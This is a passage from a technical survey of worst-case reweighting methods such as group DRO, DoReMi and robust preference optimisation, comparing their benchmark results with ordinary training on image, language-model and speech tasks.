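| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Smiling or not | Watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Blond or not | Sex | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |

Group DRO helped a great deal on the squares but not on the faces. It raised accuracy from 9.2% to 53.9% on images of tumours from two hospitals. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images that the network had already memorised.

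The last column is for counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which creates new training images. A generative model alters an image until the classifier's prediction changes. If a separate judge decides that the correct label is still the same, the altered image joins the training set with that label. CFKD's success fits the theory of Zhai and colleagues, since adding examples can change the solution even when reweighting the existing ones can't. CFKD also had extra help from the judge, a network that the researchers had trained on balanced data to stand in for a human expert.

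Choosing settings was difficult too. Each rare group had only two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

### New domains: DomainBed and WILDS

In all the tests so far, every test group also appeared in training. New domains pose a problem besides memorisation, since they may not resemble any mixture of the training domains.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare nine methods, including ERM and group DRO, under equal conditions on seven image datasets. Each dataset is divided into domains, which in PACS are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers left out one domain at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing one. They tried 20 combinations of settings each time and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

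No method clearly beat ERM. The study's version of ERM also beat the best published results of specialised methods, scoring 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles), compared with 84.5% and 65.5%. Part of this lead came from a larger network and more varied training images. Earlier studies had often given such advantages to the new method but not to the ERM baseline. In the later DomainBed comparison by Eastwood and colleagues, group DRO scored 2.4 points lower than ERM on average.

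Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. One option is to pool validation data from the training domains, which assumes that the test domain will be similar. Another is to leave out each training domain in turn and average the results, which assumes that all domains come from one meta-distribution. Because that average measures typical performance, using it may lead to the wrong settings for someone who cares about the worst case.

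Zhai and colleagues cite results from WILDS and DomainBed as evidence that robust methods rarely improve much on ERM in practice, even with early stopping. But WILDS contains both subpopulation shifts and new domains. On CivilComments, which has the same groups in training and testing, group DRO beat ERM by 9 to 14 points in the tables above. On images from new cameras in iWildCam, group DRO had a higher average risk than ERM.

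#### Results since 2025

These benchmarks are now several years old, but a well-trained ERM model is still hard to beat on DomainBed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares methods on four of DomainBed's datasets. With ResNet-50, ERM had an average accuracy of 59.8%. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every domain, averaged 52.2%, and SAGM, the best method listed for that network, averaged 61.9%. ERM also averaged 61.9% when the network was DeiT-S, a small pretrained transformer. However, its accuracy on TerraIncognita, a set of camera-trap photographs, was lower with DeiT-S (42.0%) than with ResNet-50 (47.2%).

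Gains can also depend on how much of the network is trained. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new method beat the alternatives by 2 to 4 points on average when the pretrained layers stayed fixed. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on the photographs in PACS, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and invariant risk minimisation 95.2%. That test covered only one left-out domain, which was an easy one.

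Combining several networks has been more reliable. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that averaging the predictions or parameters of many ERM networks, which are trained without a worst-case objective, generally beats both a single ERM network and specialised methods. Each combination used 18 networks, so training took much more computation.

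## Worst-case reweighting in language-model training

Reweighting has little effect on a network that fits all its training data, but large language models rarely do. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its loss is the average cross-entropy per token, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is the exponential of this loss. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. Its log-perplexity on new text averaged 1.64 across the sources. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 5, the same as for a choice between five equally likely tokens.

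The loss stays this high partly because nobody can predict text perfectly. Large-scale training also usually processes each piece of text only once, as *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) notes, so the model has little chance to memorise it. A small source with a large weight may run out, in which case the model sees its text again. The model will still make errors, and the weights can influence which domains they occur in. The domains also need no separate labelling, since the people who assemble the data know which text came from Wikipedia and which from GitHub.

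Some kinds of text are inherently less predictable than others, so several of the methods below subtract a baseline from each loss, as regret-based methods do.

### Topics as domains

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, showed that adding data from a different source can make a language model worse on the original kind of text. A model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When they kept the same number of reviews and added nine news sentences for each one, the perplexity rose to 43. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so part of the rise may be because the second model saw each review fewer times.

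Their remedy, topic CVaR, limits each topic's weight to 1/α times its share of the training data. A clustering algorithm sorts the sentences into ten topics before training. During training, the method ranks the topics by their average loss so far and, starting with the highest, gives each one the most weight allowed until the weights total 100%. Suppose α is 0.2 and three topics, ranked from highest to lowest loss, supply 10%, 20% and 70% of the data. The first gets a weight of 50%, the second gets the remaining 50% and the third gets nothing.

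The baseline for each topic is an estimate of its entropy, the lowest loss any model could reach on that topic. The estimate comes from a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the one before it. This crude model overestimates the entropy, but the error is harmless if it is the same for every topic, because the topics' ranking stays the same.

When reviews made up 10% of the training data, topic CVaR's perplexity on new reviews was 5.5 points lower than ERM's. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, it was 4 points lower. Oren and colleagues measured performance on the rare source they wanted to protect, not on the worst of the ten topics.

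The method needed both the topics and the baseline. When the adversary could choose individual sentences instead of topics, perplexity exceeded 80, because the worst sentences were often garbled text. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is less predictable than reviews. The method also became unstable at small values of α, so Oren and colleagues never set α below 0.2 and gave every topic at least a tenth of its usual weight.

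### DoReMi: keeping the weights and discarding the model

Xie and colleagues use group DRO to choose training data for a larger model. The perturbation set contains all mixtures of the sources, and the method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO. Each source's score is the amount by which the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's, and the weights follow the multiplicative update described earlier.
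3. Average the weights over all the training steps, then train a large model in the ordinary way on text sampled in those proportions.

This approach relies on the result that a solution to the worst-case problem is often also a solution to ordinary training on some fixed mixture of the data. It also assumes that a mixture found with a small model suits a large one.

The score in step 2 counts only the tokens on which the proxy does worse than the reference model. If the proxy's loss is 1 higher on half of a source's tokens and 1 lower on the other half, the average difference is zero but the score is 0.5. A source can therefore gain weight just because the two models disagree about individual tokens.

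On The Pile, the method increased the share of Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, from 11% to 61% and reduced the share of scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. The table shows log-perplexity on new text. The baseline is ordinary training on The Pile's default mixture.

| Model | Worst source | Average | Sources better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, baseline | 1.71 | 1.64 | – |
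| 8B, weights from a 280M proxy | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 of 22 |
| 8B, weights from a 1B proxy | 1.58 | 1.54 | 22 of 22 |
| 1B, baseline | 1.94 | 1.87 | – |
| 1B, weights from a 1B proxy | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |
| 1B proxy itself | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |

With the weights from the 280M proxy, the 8B model's average accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than the baseline's. It reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, and finding the weights took 8% as much computation as training the 8B model.

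The model improved on the worst source and on every other source, including those that lost almost all their weight. The default mixture was apparently inefficient for every source. If it had been good on average and only unfair to some sources, protecting the worst one should have made the model worse on others. Xie and colleagues suggest that the most and least predictable kinds of text need few examples, and that more of the text in between helps on every source.

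The 1B proxy, which was trained directly with group DRO, did worse than the baseline on all 22 sources. These results therefore support the claim that DoReMi finds a useful mixture more strongly than the claim that worst-case training produces a good model. The mixture is also not unique, since the 1B proxy gave the largest increase to a different collection of web text.

The method had less effect on a dataset with only eight sources, where the first set of weights did about as well as equal proportions. Xie and colleagues then trained a new reference model with those weights and repeated the procedure. The second set matched weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

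#### Later comparisons

*Aioli* (2024) tested several methods of choosing data mixtures against stratified sampling, which draws equally from every source. No existing method consistently had a lower average perplexity than stratified sampling, and some were up to 6.9 points worse. The paper's own method beat stratified sampling on all six datasets, but only by 0.27 points on average.

*DataFlex* (2026) compared DoReMi with the sources' natural proportions. For a model with 3 billion parameters, DoReMi reduced overall log-perplexity from 3.409 to 3.358, a drop of about 5% in perplexity. It also raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, from 25.17% to 25.62%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the difference means very little.

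These headline results are averages, so they don't show whether DoReMi protects the worst source. Processing text only once also means that the adversary's updates rely on a single noisy measurement from each batch. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, this can make the weights oscillate so much that finding a stable mixture requires a large part of the training text.

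### Grouping problems by how often the model solves them

After this first stage, developers often train a language model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times and receives a reward for each correct answer. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. The "group" in the name is the set of attempts at one problem and is unrelated to group DRO.

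Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, add an adversary that reweights the problems:

1. For each problem, track how often at least one of eight attempts has recently been correct. Use this pass rate to sort the problems into ten groups, from 0–10% to 90–100%.
2. Keep a running average of the training loss in each group, and give the group a weight that grows exponentially with this average.
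3. Multiply the advantages of each attempt by its group's weight.

The adversary is a bandit algorithm, so it learns only from the groups in the current batch. Its perturbation set contains all mixtures of the ten groups, and the exponential weights smooth the maximum into a log-sum-exp. During training, a problem moves to a higher group as the model gets better at it.

Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 base model on 14,100 mathematics problems, with an average of four attempts per problem. They also tested a method that varies the number of attempts per problem from 2 to 12 between groups instead of changing the weights. The table gives pass@8, the percentage of test problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts, with the relative gain over GRPO in brackets.

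| Model | GRPO | Reweighted problems | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.74 | 55.68 (+9.74%) | 56.14 (+10.64%) |
| 4B | 56.31 | 63.70 (+13.13%) | 62.27 (+10.59%) |
| 8B | 62.04 | 67.60 (+8.96%) | 67.75 (+9.20%) |

The gains for the reweighted problems are 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 percentage points. All the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run and measure overall performance, not performance on the worst group.

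Panaganti and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst group only in what they call a toy study, which used a standard set of mathematics problems. With one attempt per problem, this accuracy was 33.9% for GRPO, 37.7% for a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% for their method.

#### Robustness or a better curriculum?

The adversary gave the most weight to groups with pass rates between 60% and 90%, rather than to the problems that the model almost never solves.

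GRPO can learn the most from these groups. If all four attempts at a problem fail, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect on the update. The following figures assume that attempts are independent. In the lowest group, all four attempts fail at least 95% of the time, so extra weight has almost no effect. A pass rate of 60% to 90% over eight attempts corresponds to a success rate of 11% to 25% on a single attempt, so four attempts include at least one success 37% to 68% of the time.

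The adversary's loss doesn't measure how often the model fails, so the group with the highest loss may not be the one with the most failures. The advantages for each problem sum to zero. Until the model has moved away from the version that produced the attempts, this makes the average loss on a problem just a small penalty for differing from the original base model, whether the attempts were right or wrong.

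The headline gains therefore look more like the result of a better curriculum, or choice of what to practise at each stage. The second method supports this reading because it achieved similar gains without giving any problem a larger weight, by making more attempts at problems where extra attempts make the updates less noisy.

An ablation could test this more directly by replacing the adversary with a simple rule that favours the same middle groups. If the rule did equally well, the worst-case objective would be unnecessary. The comparison would need to match the size of the updates, because the method doesn't rescale its weights to average 1 and may simply be training with larger steps. Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested all the components and their interactions.

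Testing for robustness would also require fixed groups, such as algebra and geometry. Groups defined by pass rate can't show progress on the worst group, because every problem in the lowest group has a pass rate below 10% by definition.

### Training on people's preferences

Developers also train language models on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the one they prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats this as a classification problem with the loss

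−ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

The margin m is proportional to the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, minus the amount by which it has raised that of the rejected one. Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) averages a loss based on this margin over all pairs, so the preferences of the largest group of annotators have the most influence.

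*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) replaces the average loss with the worst loss over groups, so the perturbation set contains all mixtures of the groups. The model also receives the group each prompt comes from. This matters when groups disagree about the same pair of responses, because a model without that information could not match every group's preference. Compared with non-robust baselines, the method improved results for the worst-off group and made losses more equal across groups.

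An earlier paper, *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023), handled data without group labels by inferring the groups during training. Group DRO over these inferred groups outperformed PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. We cannot infer performance on the worst group from this result alone.

Another option that needs no groups is to train for the worst case over a ball of distributions around the observed preferences. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) lists a version of DPO by Xu and colleagues that uses either a KL or a Wasserstein ball. A KL ball gives more weight to pairs where the model disagrees with the annotator, whether the annotator's choice reflects a minority preference or a careless labelling error.

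*TPO* (2026) combines three kinds of shift: changes in the mix of groups, small changes to the numerical representation of a prompt, and flipped preference labels. We can work out the effect of the flips by hand. A flipped label turns the loss into −ln σ(−m), which equals −ln σ(m) + m. If the adversary may flip a label with probability up to ρ, where ρ is below one half, the worst-case loss for a positive margin is

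−ln σ(m) + ρm.

The robust loss is smallest at m = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.2 when ρ is 10%. The ordinary loss, by contrast, keeps falling as m grows, so training on it pushes the model towards ever greater certainty about a single person's choice. But a model flexible enough to reach the margin that minimises the robust loss on every training pair would do so whatever weights the groups had.

### Distillation from several teachers

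In the study described earlier, Chen and colleagues trained a small language model with separate teachers for mathematics, code and instruction following. They trace three problems with ordinary group DRO to the losses it compares and to its weights, which depend on the sum of all past losses:

- **Noise accumulates.** On 54% of ordinary steps, the gap between the two highest losses was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. The errors add up like a random walk, which also tends to drift towards the noisier domain.
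- **Spikes persist.** The loss on code briefly rose to about 30 times its usual level, and the weight on code went from 0.30 to 0.56. It stayed high until the end of training, even though code was no longer the worst domain.
- **The losses are not comparable.** Dividing each loss by its initial value puts the teachers on the same scale but hides setbacks. If one domain's loss falls from 1 to 0.2 and then doubles to 0.4, it still looks better than a domain that has only fallen from 1 to 0.8.

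Their method therefore calculates a new base mixture at each update instead of adjusting the old weights. The base mixture gives more weight to domains that are still improving quickly. To limit spikes, the method keeps each new loss within a range around the recent median. It then applies DRO over mixtures within a limited KL divergence of the base mixture, to protect domains whose performance has fallen from its best level. Every domain keeps a minimum share of the mixture.

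To test the limit on spikes, the researchers multiplied one loss by 64 for a single step. Forty steps later, the spike still shifted the mixture by 0.027 without the limit and by 0.002 with it. In a comparison on recorded training data, the final reweighting step raised the average share from 28% to 38% for the domain that had slipped furthest.

Chen and colleagues also ranked seven methods on six benchmarks, two for each domain. The average ranks were 1.50 for the new method, 2.58 and 2.67 for two methods that track each domain's progress without a worst-case objective, 3.42 for ordinary group DRO and 5.83 for a fixed mixture. Ordinary group DRO was useful despite its instability, since it beat the fixed mixture on all six benchmarks, but each of the two progress-based methods beat ordinary group DRO on four.

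The study also reports results for each domain separately. The small model trained with ordinary group DRO scored below the specialised teachers on only one of the six benchmarks, a mathematics test, by 0.5 percentage points. When trained with the new method, it scored above them on all six.

Restricting the adversary also reduced errors in a study of speech recognition. Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, trained a network on four prediction tasks that used the same recordings, and treated each task as a group. At one point in training, the unrestricted adversary put all its weight on a task with a loss of 3.35, although the other losses were between 3.29 and 3.31. After further training on transcribed speech, the network's average word error rate over five languages was 9.1%, compared with 8.9% for equal weights. Adding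 a KL penalty for moving away from equal weights reduced the error rate to 8.4%.

These averages do not measure performance on the worst task. The weights were also nearly equal, at 23% to 28%, in an example from training with the penalty. It is surprising that such a small change would reduce the error by half a percentage point, so some of the gain may be chance variation between runs.
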